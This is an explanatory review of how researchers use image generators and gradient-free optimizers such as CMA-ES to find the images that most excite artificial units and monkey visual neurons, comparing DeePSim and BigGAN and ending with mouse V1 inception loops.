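Xiao and Kreiman repeated the test on 100 units from each of four layers in seven networks. The networks were CaffeNet, five deeper networks, and PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's architecture but was trained on photographs of scenes. In 26 of the 28 layers, the synthesized images drove the units significantly more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph. The exceptions were the early layers of two Inception networks, where the search did not significantly beat even 10,000 random photographs.

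These results show that the search is efficient, but not that it finds the best image the generator can make. A photograph is a fairly weak standard, because ImageNet may not contain a unit's preferred image.

### Starting points and generators

The search reached similar activations from different random starting codes, with a typical variation below 10 percent across 10 sets of codes. However, another test suggests that not every run had reached the highest possible activation.

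Xiao and Kreiman started some searches from the 20 photographs that excited a unit most, from 20 middling ones, or from the 20 worst. To turn a photograph into a code, they either adjusted a code until its image matched the photograph's pixels, or used the photograph's activations in fc6, the layer the generator was trained to invert. For units in conv2, an early layer, starting from better photographs made no difference. For output units, with the fc6 method, each step from worst to middling to best raised the median relative activation by about 0.35. The generator could therefore produce better images than the searches from random codes had found, even though those searches had all reached similar activations.

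Starting the search from middling or poor photographs worked no better than starting from random codes, and an experimenter rarely has a neuron's 20 best images out of a million. Random codes are therefore a reasonable starting point, but agreement between runs is weak evidence that a search has finished.

A DeePSim generator trained on scenes performed about as well as the version trained on ImageNet, both on CaffeNet and on PlacesCNN. In an earlier preprint, *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (2019), Xiao and Kreiman also compared generators that inverted different layers of CaffeNet. Most of those based on the fourth convolutional layer or later worked about equally well. Searching over raw pixels worked poorly except for conv2 units, whose preferences are simple enough to find without a generator.

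All of these generators were versions of DeePSim, however, so the comparison leaves open how a different kind of generator would perform.

### Simulated spikes and three optimizers

To imitate a neuron's noise, Xiao and Kreiman replaced each activation with a random Poisson spike count, scaled so that a good photograph evoked about 20 spikes. The genetic algorithm did worse with this noise, but it still beat random photographs in all five layers they tested except CaffeNet's output layer. Even when a good photograph evoked only 5 spikes, the search beat every ImageNet photograph for about half the units in all but the deepest layer.

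They also compared the genetic algorithm with two optimizers that move a single central code. Finite-difference gradient descent estimates the gradient by trial. It makes small random changes δᵢ to the central code c, and shows the images from c + δᵢ and c − δᵢ. If the responses are yᵢ₊ and yᵢ₋, the new center is

c′ = c + η · Σᵢ (yᵢ₊ − yᵢ₋) · δᵢ / ‖δᵢ‖²,

where η sets the size of the step. If adding δᵢ increases the response, the center moves along δᵢ, and if it lowers the response, the center moves the other way.

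Natural evolution strategies (NES) treat the samples as draws from a bell-shaped distribution of width σ around the center, and try to raise the average response over that whole distribution. The center moves according to

c′ = c + η · (1/nσ²) · Σᵢ sᵢδᵢ,

where n is the number of pairs, the sum runs over both members of every pair, and sᵢ is the score of a sample at displacement δᵢ. This is close to the finite-difference rule, but NES also adjusts σ. The width grows when samples far from the center score better than near ones, and otherwise shrinks.

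Without noise, finite differences and NES both did better than the genetic algorithm in late layers and worse in early ones. With noise, neither method beat the genetic algorithm in any layer. NES matched it in the two output layers tested, while finite differences did worse in every layer and often found no good image.

Noise makes finite differences unreliable. Suppose one image of a pair evokes 20.5 spikes on average and the other 19.5. The difference between two single counts has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 6.3. The image with the lower average will evoke at least as many spikes as the other in about 47 percent of comparisons, so the estimated gradient is mostly noise. Larger changes to the code would give clearer differences, but a less accurate estimate of the slope at the center.

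### How CMA-ES works

Rose and colleagues used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) in their monkey experiments. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the algorithm's search as a cloud of possible codes with a center m, an overall width σ and a shape C. The shape is a covariance matrix, a table of how far the cloud extends in each direction. C usually starts as the identity matrix, which makes the cloud round.

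In each generation, the algorithm draws λ codes from the cloud:

zₖ = m + σ · N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ.

Here N(0, C) is a random vector from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The neuron or unit responds to the λ images, and the algorithm ranks the codes by response. The new center is a weighted average of the best μ codes,

m′ = Σᵢ wᵢ z₍ᵢ₎,

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the code with the i-th highest response. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the best codes. Because many codes contribute to the average, one lucky burst of spikes moves the center only a little.

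The algorithm also keeps a fading record of the center's recent moves, called the evolution path:

p′ = (1 − c_c) · p + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) · (m′ − m)/σ.

The constant c_c sets how quickly old moves fade, and μ_eff is the effective number of codes in the weighted average. The square root keeps p′ on the same scale as a single random step. Moves in the same direction add up in the path, and opposite moves cancel.

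The path then helps to reshape the cloud:

C′ = (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · p′p′ᵀ + c_μ · Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ, with yᵢ = (z₍ᵢ₎ − m)/σ.

The term with C keeps most of the cloud's old shape. The term with c₁ stretches the cloud along the evolution path, so the next generation extends further in a direction that has kept working. The term with c_μ stretches it along the steps yᵢ that led to this generation's best codes. If the response depends on a diagonal combination of code entries, the cloud should gradually stretch along that diagonal.

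Finally, the width changes:

σ′ = σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ) · (‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)].

Here p_σ is a second evolution path, which the algorithm calculates after undoing the stretch in C, and E‖N(0, I)‖ is the path's average length if the moves were random. The algorithm takes larger steps when the path is longer than this, because successive moves are pointing in similar directions, and smaller steps when it is shorter, because the moves are canceling, perhaps as the center circles a peak. The constants c_σ and d_σ control how fast the width changes.

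### The optimizers in silico and in monkeys

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, tested 12 gradient-free optimizers on units from AlexNet and from a ResNet trained to resist adversarial images. Each search had only 3,000 presentations, which is closer to a typical session than 10,000. They divided each result by the highest activation any optimizer reached for the same unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.70, and a simplified version, DiagonalCMA, 0.68. The next best optimizer averaged 0.35, and random codes averaged 0.14.

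They then compared three versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm from the original monkey experiments, on 70 AlexNet units. CMA-ES reached 1.67 times the genetic algorithm's average score overall, with ratios of 1.96 without noise, 1.52 with moderate noise and 1.46 with high noise. The standard deviation of the noise was 20 percent of the response at the moderate level and 50 percent at the high level, the same as for a Poisson neuron averaging 25 and 4 spikes, respectively.

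The table gives scores for the genetic algorithm (GA) and for Cholesky-CMA-ES, a faster version of CMA-ES that Wang and Ponce later used in monkeys. A score of 1 is the highest noise-free activation any optimizer found for a unit.

| AlexNet layer | GA, no noise | CMA-ES, no noise | GA, high noise | CMA-ES, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| conv5 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
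| fc6 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| fc8 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

All the searches used the DeePSim generator, and a score below 1 means that it had produced a better image for the same unit in another run. The generator's limited range therefore cannot explain these scores. For late-layer units with high noise, even CMA-ES missed about two thirds of the activation known to be available. An incomplete search may miss just as much in a noisy neuron with complex preferences.

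Wang and Ponce also tested both algorithms in vivo, on the same recording sites in V1, V4 and IT of two monkeys. They interleaved the images from the two searches so that a change in the recording would affect both alike. They excluded 2 of the 14 experiments because neither algorithm raised the firing rate. In the other 12, they divided the firing rates by the highest average rate that CMA-ES reached in any generation. The final normalized rate was 0.91 for CMA-ES and 0.63 for the genetic algorithm. CMA-ES was therefore 44 percent higher, close to the high-noise result in silico.

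The benchmark predicted which algorithm would win in monkeys and roughly by how much. At one IT site, a photograph of a masked caretaker had beaten the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved with the genetic algorithm, and it now seems more likely that the search was at fault there, rather than the generator. But their runs lasted up to 250 generations, while these monkey runs lasted 20 to 80, so some of the genetic algorithm's deficit may only be due to its being slower.

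Unexpectedly, CMA-ES succeeded with almost no help from its distinctive feature, the adaptation of C. Hansen's recommended learning rates shrink with the square of the number of code entries, and DeePSim codes have 4,096. With 40 codes per generation and μ_eff at about 10, the cloud's shape would take around 1.7 million generations to change substantially. Wang and Ponce found that the cloud stayed almost perfectly round throughout the search. After 75 generations, its variance was 0.3 percent greater in its longest direction than in its shortest with standard CMA-ES, and 0.02 percent greater with the Cholesky version. Learning the shape properly would mean estimating more than 8 million separate entries of C from 3,000 noisy responses.

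Wang and Ponce attribute the success instead to local steps that become finer during the run. With DeePSim, multiplying the code by a constant mainly changes the image's contrast, while changing the code's direction changes the pattern. The code grows longer during a run, so a step of the same size turns it through a smaller angle. The average angle between codes in a generation fell from 90 to 29 degrees, although the step size σ fell only from 3.0 to 2.3. To test this explanation, they wrote SphereCMA, which holds the code's length constant, never adapts the covariance matrix C, and shrinks the angle on a schedule. SphereCMA clearly beat the other versions when there was no noise, but had no clear advantage with noise.

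Codes grew to an average length of 391 in simulations where pure noise replaced the responses, and to 395 in runs driven by AlexNet units, so almost all of the growth happens without any preference for longer codes. Longer codes produce images with higher contrast, and many neurons fire more at higher contrast, so part of the rise in firing during a CMA-ES run may come from this drift. The drift might also account for some of the 44 percent advantage over the genetic algorithm, if that algorithm's codes grew more slowly. Comparing the two sets of final images at equal contrast would show whether it does.

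### Which directions of the code change the image

Most directions in DeePSim's code barely affect the image. To measure this, Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, used a distance between images based on the early layers of a recognition network, which approximates human judgments of similarity. Let d²(z₀, z) be the squared distance between the images G(z₀) and G(z). It is zero when z = z₀ and increases around that point, so its slope there is zero and its curvature describes how fast the image changes. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives that contains this curvature. For a small change v in the code,

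d²(z₀, z₀ + v) ≈ ½ vᵀHv.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in code space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the image changes along its eigenvector. For example, suppose a generator turns a code (z₁, z₂) into two pixels with values 10z₁ and 0.1z₂, and d is the Euclidean distance between images. The squared distance for a change (v₁, v₂) is then 100v₁² + 0.01v₂², so H has eigenvalues 200 and 0.02. A step along z₁ changes the image 100 times as much as an equal step along z₂. In a trained generator, the directions that change the image most usually combine many entries of the code, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues identify these directions.

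For DeePSim, 297 of the 4,096 directions accounted for 99 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. For BigGAN, 10 of 256 did. The important directions were also similar at different points in each code space, so a single average Hessian can be used for a whole search. Wang and Ponce asked 185 people whether they saw changes in images from four other generators or parts of generators, including BigGAN's noise code. About 94 percent saw a change along the top directions and 49 percent along the bottom ones, even though the steps along the top directions were 5 to 10 times smaller.

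The reason so few directions matter is uncertain. Real photographs may vary in relatively few important ways, or training may align the generator's layers so that each amplifies the same directions.

A random change to a DeePSim code has on average only 7 percent of its squared length in the 297 important directions. The other 93 percent hardly alters the image, so the neuron's response can't steer the search there, and the code drifts at random. If the important directions are identified beforehand, the optimizer can search only those. When Wang and Ponce restricted CMA-ES to 500 directions, it reached activations as high as with all 4,096. In BigGAN's code space, using the Hessian to choose the step sizes raised activations. The Hessian supplies in advance the information about shape that CMA-ES is too slow to build up in C.

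They later checked whether searches in monkeys had moved along the important directions. Among the top 800 directions, the distance that 264 evolutions traveled along each direction correlated with its eigenvalue at 0.32. Searches driven by noise from the same starting codes gave 0.20 to 0.22, so only part of the correlation comes from the neurons. A smooth path through code space is even weaker evidence that neurons guided the search, because the paths of typical runs and noise-driven runs both follow cosine waves when projected onto their main axes. Codes that are far apart can produce nearly identical images, so researchers need to compare the results of repeated runs as images rather than as codes.

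### The dip between two optimized images

Xiao and Kreiman took pairs of images that separate searches had produced for the same unit and generated new images along the straight line between their codes. These images still excited the units more than most photographs did, but the midpoint images excited them clearly less than the images at either end, especially in fc6 and fc8.

One possible explanation is that the unit's response has several separate peaks. A search that climbs one of them would then reveal only part of what the unit responds to. The average of several evolved images could also drive the unit weakly, even if each image drives it strongly.

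A dip can also occur when there is only one connected set of good images. For example, suppose a unit responds to a dark spot anywhere in the picture, and one search produces a spot on the left while another produces a spot on the right. Halfway between their codes, the generator may draw two faint spots, which excite the unit less. Sliding a single spot across the picture would keep the response high, but the codes for those images lie along a curve, and the straight line between the two codes leaves it. Xiao and Kreiman mention both possibilities, and the response at the midpoint alone cannot distinguish them. A search for a path that keeps the response high would be a better test.

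The generator may also contribute to the dip. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) notes that even advanced image generators often change their output abruptly during interpolation, so a midpoint image may contain features of neither end. DeePSim is smoother than most, but if two of its codes have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their midpoint is only 71 percent as long, so the image should have lower contrast. That would weaken the response of almost any unit, although it does not readily explain why the dip was deepest in late layers. Moving between the codes along an arc of constant length would remove this effect.

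### From artificial units to neurons

The main limitation of all these tests is that the generator and its targets both come from image classifiers trained on similar photographs. The 2019 preprint suggests that DeePSim may suit this kind of search because such networks represent images in similar ways. Success across seven networks is therefore weak evidence that the generator can produce the images an IT neuron prefers. In later experiments, artificial units and neurons differed in which of two generators drove them better.

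The size of the gains may not carry over to neurons either. A neuron's firing rate has a limit, but the goldfish unit's activation does not, so an image with exaggerated goldfish features can push the activation far above its value for any photograph. A search on artificial units can also produce meaningless patterns that strongly activate a unit, like the noise that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper. Wang and Ponce included the adversarially trained ResNet partly to guard against this.

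Simulated noise leaves out much of the variability in a recording. In both benchmarks, each response depended only on the current image and an independent random draw. In a real experiment, the neuron adapts, the monkey's attention and gaze shift, and the electrode may move. These changes can last for many generations, so averaging over the images in one generation does not remove them. In the interleaved monkey experiments, CMA-ES kept its advantage under these conditions, but the comparison included only 12 experiments.

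## One neuron, two generators

The searches described so far all used versions of DeePSim as the generator network. To test a different kind of generator, Wang and Ponce ran two searches at the same recording site in monkeys, one with DeePSim and one with BigGAN. In posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), the two searches often ended with images that looked very different but made the site fire about equally.

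### How the generators differ

Wang and Ponce describe DeePSim's images as textures and BigGAN's as objects. To measure the difference, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between 50,000 images from each generator and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The calculation passes both sets through a recognition network, which turns each image into a list of feature values. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices describing how the features vary within each set, then

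FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two sets with means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would have an FID of 4 + 1 = 5.

Random pixels have an FID of about 416 to ImageNet, DeePSim's images 197, and BigGAN's 10. BigGAN's score is for codes that represent ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With random category codes it rose to 44, which is probably a better estimate for images produced by a search, since a search can leave those categories. COCO, another collection of real photographs, also scored 44, so a low FID to ImageNet shows that images resemble ImageNet, which is not quite the same as being realistic.

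DeePSim reconstructed photographs much more closely than BigGAN did. For each of 101 photographs, a program adjusted the code to bring the generator's image as close as possible to the original. The median pixel correlation with the original was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN's range of images therefore seems narrower, but its codes may also be harder to search, so the program may have missed some images that BigGAN could make.

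### Two searches at one site

At the start of each session, Wang and Ponce mapped the site's receptive field and placed the images there. They then ran the two searches with their images interleaved, as in the earlier comparison of optimizers. Each image appeared once, for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 150 milliseconds. Its score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared.

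Both searches used CMA-ES, the optimizer that had outperformed the original genetic algorithm. The settings were the same except for the step size, which the researchers tuned on artificial units. Only the codes change during a search, although a news article from the researchers' institute, John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, describes the generator as gradually learning the neuron's preferences.

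The researchers ran 170 paired sessions in two monkeys and kept 154 after excluding those with unstable recordings or fewer than 15 generations. These 154 sessions do not represent 154 independent neurons, because they came from fewer than 90 electrode locations, and one location supplied nine sessions. Most recordings also combined spikes from several neurons.

### Success by visual area

Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two (p < 0.01).

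| Area | Sessions | DeePSim succeeded | BigGAN succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

DeePSim's success rate fell from V1 to PIT while BigGAN's rose, and in PIT the two were almost equal. Loosening the significance threshold to p < 0.05 raises BigGAN's overall success rate from 55 to 68 percent but barely changes DeePSim's, from 74 to 75 percent. Two V1 sessions then count as successes for both generators. The stricter threshold is safer because the test compares the start with a high point picked from the whole run, and chance alone will often make some later generation look better.

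The success rates also understate how well BigGAN's images drove neurons. Its starting images already evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's starting textures in all three areas, so its searches had less room to increase the response.

Rose and colleagues had found that DeePSim searches beat the reference images less often in IT than in V1, possibly because DeePSim is worse at making what IT neurons respond to. But some of the failures probably come from the site, for example from a weak signal, rather than from the generator. In PIT, BigGAN failed about as often as DeePSim, even though it generates realistic objects, and each generator was more likely to succeed at sites where the other did.

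A possible reason for BigGAN's failure in V1 is that a V1 neuron responds only to a small part of the image, and BigGAN may have to change the whole object to change the edge there. DeePSim can combine contours and textures more freely, which may make it easier to adjust one patch. A lack of edges is unlikely to explain BigGAN's failure, since photographs of objects are full of them.

### Final responses and speed

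Wang and Ponce compared final responses after dividing each site's firing rates by the highest average that either search reached in any generation. In V1 and V4, DeePSim's final images evoked significantly stronger responses than BigGAN's. In V4 sessions where both searches succeeded at the looser threshold, the normalized responses averaged 0.90 for DeePSim and 0.78 for BigGAN. In PIT they averaged 0.821 and 0.820, each with a standard error of about 0.02, so the true difference could be a few percent in either direction.

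The two generators' images evoked equal responses in PIT on average, but in more than 40 percent of sessions, BigGAN's images evoked higher responses throughout. Sites may therefore differ in which generator's images they respond to more strongly.

Still, the PIT result is useful evidence about the generators' limits, because BigGAN's more realistic images gave no clear advantage on average. If DeePSim could not produce something important to most PIT sites, its searches should have ended with much weaker responses than BigGAN's, unless BigGAN also lacked something equally important.

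Successful DeePSim searches also took longer in higher areas, reaching 80 percent of their maximum rise after an average of 10 generations in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in PIT. BigGAN searches took no longer in PIT than in V4. In PIT sessions where both searches succeeded, BigGAN took 17.7 generations and DeePSim 22.3. This difference is hard to interpret because BigGAN's code has 256 numbers and DeePSim's has 4,096, and a smaller space can be quicker to search regardless of what the neuron responds to. DeePSim's slowdown across areas is more informative because the code space stayed the same.

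### What alignment measures

Wang and Ponce call how well a generator suits a neuron "alignment", and they judge it by success rate, response strength and speed. An optimizer observes the response only as a function of the code, f(G(z)). If a small change in the code slightly rotates an edge that matters to the neuron, the response rises or falls gradually, and the optimizer can follow the slope. If the same small change also replaces a bird with a dog, the response may jump up and down, and the optimizer can learn little from the scores about where to go next.

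In John's article, Wang compares the neuron and generator to a patron and an artist who speak different languages. The comparison illustrates the difficulty of steering a generator, but alignment also depends on which images the generator can produce. A low final response could occur because the generator is hard to steer or because it cannot produce an image that drives the neuron strongly, and the measures of alignment do not distinguish between the two.

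Wang and Ponce consider whether BigGAN did worse only because it is harder to steer. They argue that DeePSim would then have done better in every area, but its advantage disappeared in PIT. Difficulty of steering therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though it could still explain part of BigGAN's poor performance in V1 and V4.

Another limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the generators differ in architecture, training objective and how they represent images. The experiment shows that changing the generator changes the result, but not which difference is responsible. "Texture" and "object" are convenient labels for the two sets of images, but they don't cover everything that varied. A cleaner comparison would change one property at a time, for instance by training the same architecture on two different objectives.

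### Early and late responses

The score averaged spikes over 150 milliseconds, so two images could get the same score with different patterns of firing over time. This often happened in PIT. Wang and Ponce divided the responses into 10-millisecond bins and found that DeePSim's images evoked more firing from about 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onward.

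They interpret this as PIT neurons responding first to textures and later to objects. The pattern held after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In a separate analysis of the timing of the increase in firing during a search, the increase also came later for BigGAN, but the evidence in individual bins was weaker, with uncorrected p-values from 0.004 to 0.035.

Contrast may explain part of the delay. Visual neurons generally respond later to images with lower contrast, and the two generators' images differed in contrast as well as in brightness, color and sharpness. Wang and Ponce report no comparable shift in V4. However, V4 responses to DeePSim's images were stronger only until about 110 milliseconds, after which responses to both generators' images were similar. Responses to BigGAN's images therefore rose relative to DeePSim's in V4 too, although they did not become stronger. Repeating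 the measurement with final images matched for contrast would help separate a change in selectivity from a simple delay.

Independent evidence suggests that selectivity in inferotemporal cortex can change within a single response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) examined face patches, groups of face-selective cells in macaques. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, the cells at first responded to images of any object, then rapidly switched to responding only to faces. This makes a later preference for objects in PIT more plausible, though the switch was from objects to faces rather than from textures to objects.

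### Different images, equal responses

At one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface. The BigGAN search began with something like an alpaca and ended with a birdlike animal on grass. The final images evoked similar firing rates. A researcher who had run only one of these searches might have concluded that the site preferred brown curved surfaces or birds, depending on the generator.

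Wang and Ponce propose that the site responded to a local feature that both images contained, in this case a curved edge that also formed the bird's neck. At another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red center, and DeePSim produced a patchwork of colors with a similar orange-red area in the same place. Alternatively, a site may respond to several unrelated things, and each search found a different one. Researchers who study artificial networks call such units polysemantic.

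To look for shared features, they made an attribution mask for each search, which maps the parts of the image most closely associated with the site's firing. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet divides an image into a 13 by 13 grid and calculates a set of features for each square. Using all the images from the search, they fitted a separate linear regression for each square to predict the site's responses from that square's features. The better the prediction, the higher the square's value in the mask.

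They then compared the DeePSim mask with the BigGAN mask. The median correlation was 0.13 for searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites. The difference is highly significant (p < 10⁻⁶), but the effect is small, since a correlation of 0.13 means that one mask accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. Correlations for the same site ranged from −0.18 to 0.60.

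Noise in the masks will have lowered the correlation, and comparing two DeePSim searches at the same site would show how high the correlation could reasonably be. The masks could also include parts of the image that the neuron ignored, because firing rose during a successful search and anything in the image that changed steadily over the same period would help to predict firing.

More importantly, the masks show which part of each image a site responded to, but they don't identify the features that drove the response. A neuron has one receptive field, so its masks should overlap even if it responds to a curved edge in one image and something unrelated in the other. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the images share features.

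The regression weights come closer to testing this because they indicate which AlexNet features predicted the response. Their median correlation was 0.034 for pairs from the same site and 0.003 for pairs from different sites. A random same-site pair will have a higher correlation than a random different-site pair about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference between the groups.

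Wang and Ponce also compared the final images directly, using the features of a network trained to resist adversarial images. The average similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for those from different sites. To bring out the features that mattered, they fitted an encoding model to each search and synthesized a new image from it. The similarities rose to 0.539 and 0.521, but the gap hardly changed, at about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation in both cases. The different-site comparison also mixed V1, V4 and PIT, so some of the extra similarity between same-site images may reflect what neurons in the same area have in common.

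All these results support the explanation Wang and Ponce favor, and similar images also tended to evoke similar patterns of firing over time (a correlation of 0.29). But the effects are too small to show that shared local features explain why the two images drove a site equally. They also fit a mixture in which some sites respond to one shared feature and others to several unrelated ones. Because most recordings combined several neurons, a site could respond to two unrelated features even if each of its neurons responds to only one.

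A more direct test would be to present the shared feature alone, and then both images with that feature removed. If the orange-red area drives the site strongly by itself, and neither image does so without it, the shared-feature explanation is probably right.

### One peak or several

*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022), an earlier study by the same researchers, provides some support for each explanation. Wang and Ponce examined level sets, the sets of images that evoke the same response from a neuron. For one PIT neuron, the search had produced a reddish-pink round object. Around that image they found a loop of others that all evoked about 80 percent of the maximum response. Along the loop, the object stayed round while its color passed through nearly every hue. Photographs that drove the neuron well included an orange, a green apple and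 brown toast. The neuron may have been responding to a rounded shape of any color, which would explain why such different objects drove it.

Artificial units gave a different result. For each of 360 units in a ResNet, Wang and Ponce started from an image that strongly activated the unit and searched for the most different images that still produced a chosen level of activation. They then repeated the search from random starting points. If all the images at that level formed one connected set, both kinds of search should have reached about equally far. But the searches from random points reached farther, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in middle layers and more in later ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that the units have several separate peaks, especially in later layers.

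This is a stronger test than measuring the response halfway between two images, because the search can follow a curved path. But it assumes that a search starting at the peak can explore everything connected to it. A search that got stuck would leave the same gap, so the results may overstate how separate the peaks are. The results still make it plausible that a unit late in a network responds strongly to unrelated images. The same could be true of some PIT neurons.

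### Artificial units favored DeePSim

Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on units in artificial networks. DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer they tested, including the final layer, where each unit represents an object category. This also held when they used gradients instead of CMA-ES. The gap narrowed in later layers, as it did along the visual pathway in monkeys.

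They take this as a sign that current vision models lack the flexibility of PIT, and connect it to earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. Another possible reason is that neurons have a maximum firing rate, while artificial units usually have no such ceiling. If both generators can bring a PIT neuron close to its maximum, any further advantage for DeePSim won't be visible, whereas in an artificial unit it would keep raising the score. But a ceiling doesn't explain why BigGAN came closer to DeePSim's level in PIT than in V4, so the trend across areas still suggests that BigGAN suits PIT neurons better than neurons in earlier areas.

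Tests on artificial units can mislead experimenters choosing a generator. Such tests had correctly predicted that CMA-ES would beat the genetic algorithm in monkeys, but here they would have led an experimenter to discard BigGAN, which worked as well as DeePSim in PIT.

### Tuning around an evolved image

A search returns only one image, so Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, measured how the response changed around images evolved with DeePSim. Wang's (2023) dissertation, *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, includes the study and explains the method. They first found the three directions in which the code had varied most during a search. They then took a grid of codes from a hemisphere in the space spanned by those directions and showed the monkey the resulting images. All the codes had the same length, which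 kept contrast roughly constant.

At most sites the response formed a smooth hill, falling off in every direction from the peak. A bell-shaped function on the sphere explained a median of 72 percent of the variation across 110 maps, when noise would have limited even a perfect model to about 88 percent. Leaving aside the baseline and any elongation of the hill, the function has the form

r(θ) = r_max · exp[κ(cos θ − 1)],

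where θ is the angle from the peak and κ sets how narrow the hill is. The average κ was 0.72 in V1, 1.82 in V4 and 3.19 in IT. At 60 degrees from the peak, these values leave about 70, 40 and 20 percent of the maximum response. IT neurons were therefore more sensitive to changes in their evolved images.

Wang also reports searches restricted to 50 randomly chosen dimensions of DeePSim's 4,096-dimensional code space. These searches raised firing as much as full-space searches in V1 and V2, but only 84 percent as much in V4 and 71 percent as much in IT. Images that drive V1 neurons thus seem to be common throughout DeePSim's range, while those that drive IT neurons seem to be rarer. This helps explain why DeePSim searches were slower and less successful in PIT.

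However, each map covers only a two-dimensional slice of the code space, so there could be other directions in which the image changes a lot but the response stays high.

In the 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce made similar measurements around images evolved with BigGAN, now along one line at a time. Starting from the final code z*, they moved a distance a in direction v and recorded the response

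r(a) = f(G(z* + a · v)).

They used up to 20 directions per site, half of which changed the category and half of which changed the other details. Equal steps in code can change the image by very different amounts, so they chose values of a that gave comparable changes in the image, as measured by a recognition network.

The shape of r(a) depends on where z* lies. For small a,

r(a) ≈ r(0) + r′(0) · a + ½ r″(0) · a².

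At a peak, the slope r′(0) is zero and the curvature r″(0) is normally negative, so the response falls on both sides and the curve looks like a bell. On the side of the peak, the slope is not zero, and over a short distance the curve looks like a ramp. Suppose a neuron's response is 100 · exp[−(x − 5)²/8], where x is an image feature. Testing x = 4, 5 and 6 gives responses of 88, 100 and 88, which look bell-shaped. Testing the same neuron with images at x = 1, 2 and 3 gives 14, 32 and 61, which look like a ramp.

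The recordings fitted this explanation. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 342 curves showed a significant change in response, of which 52 percent were bell-shaped and 12 percent ramp-shaped. After weaker searches, 103 curves showed a significant change, of which 25 percent were bell-shaped and 36 percent ramp-shaped.

The measurements also help check whether the search had reached a peak. The most altered images were at a distance of 0.40 from the evolved image. After weak searches, the image that drew the strongest response was on average 0.25 away, about what one would expect if the peak fell at random among the nine positions tested. After strong searches the average was 0.18, which is closer but still well above zero. Each image appeared only five to seven times, so noise must have shifted some of the apparent peaks. Others may be real, in which case even a successful BigGAN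 search often stopped before reaching the best nearby image.

Earlier studies reported ramp-shaped tuning in face-selective neurons. Wang and Ponce suggest that these neurons may have bell-shaped tuning with peaks beyond the range of the faces tested. In their own data, ramps made up a larger share of the tuning curves after weaker searches, which fits this idea but does not establish it for face-selective neurons. Making faces increasingly extreme in the direction that raises firing would test the idea, because the response should eventually fall if there is a peak.

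## Most exciting inputs for neurons in mouse primary visual cortex

In all the generator searches in monkeys, some of what appears in the final image may come from the generator rather than the neuron. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used no trained generator in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They adjusted the pixels directly, with only a hand-written prior against fine noise, so their study is a useful comparison for learned priors. In this first inception loop, they used an encoding model of mouse neurons to find the images predicted to excite each neuron most, called most exciting inputs (MEIs), and then showed these images to the same neurons.

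They chose V1 because earlier research had produced firm expectations about which images excite its neurons most. In the standard description, a V1 neuron responds most strongly to a Gabor patch, a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out toward the edges.

### Recording and modeling the neurons

On the first day, each of five awake mice saw 5,100 gray-scale photographs from ImageNet, 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times. Each photograph appeared for 500 milliseconds, followed by a gray screen for 300 to 500 milliseconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about an hour and a half. Calcium imaging recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. The response to an image was the activity between 50 and 550 milliseconds after the image appeared, so it doesn't capture any change in selectivity within that time.

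The encoding model was a convolutional neural network. Its core, three convolutional layers, calculated image features for all the neurons together. A separate readout for each neuron then took the features at one location and weighted them. Training mice to hold their gaze still is impractical, so another part of the network used the position of the pupil to estimate how far the receptive fields had shifted. A last part adjusted each neuron's predicted response for running and pupil size, which vary with the animal's state. In simplified form, the predicted response of neuron i is

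r̂ᵢ = gᵢ · h(wᵢ · v(xᵢ + Δx, yᵢ + Δy) + bᵢ).

Here v is the list of core features at a location, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the neuron's usual location, and (Δx, Δy) is the shift in gaze. The weights wᵢ and offset bᵢ are specific to the neuron, h keeps the prediction positive, and gᵢ is the adjustment for behavior.

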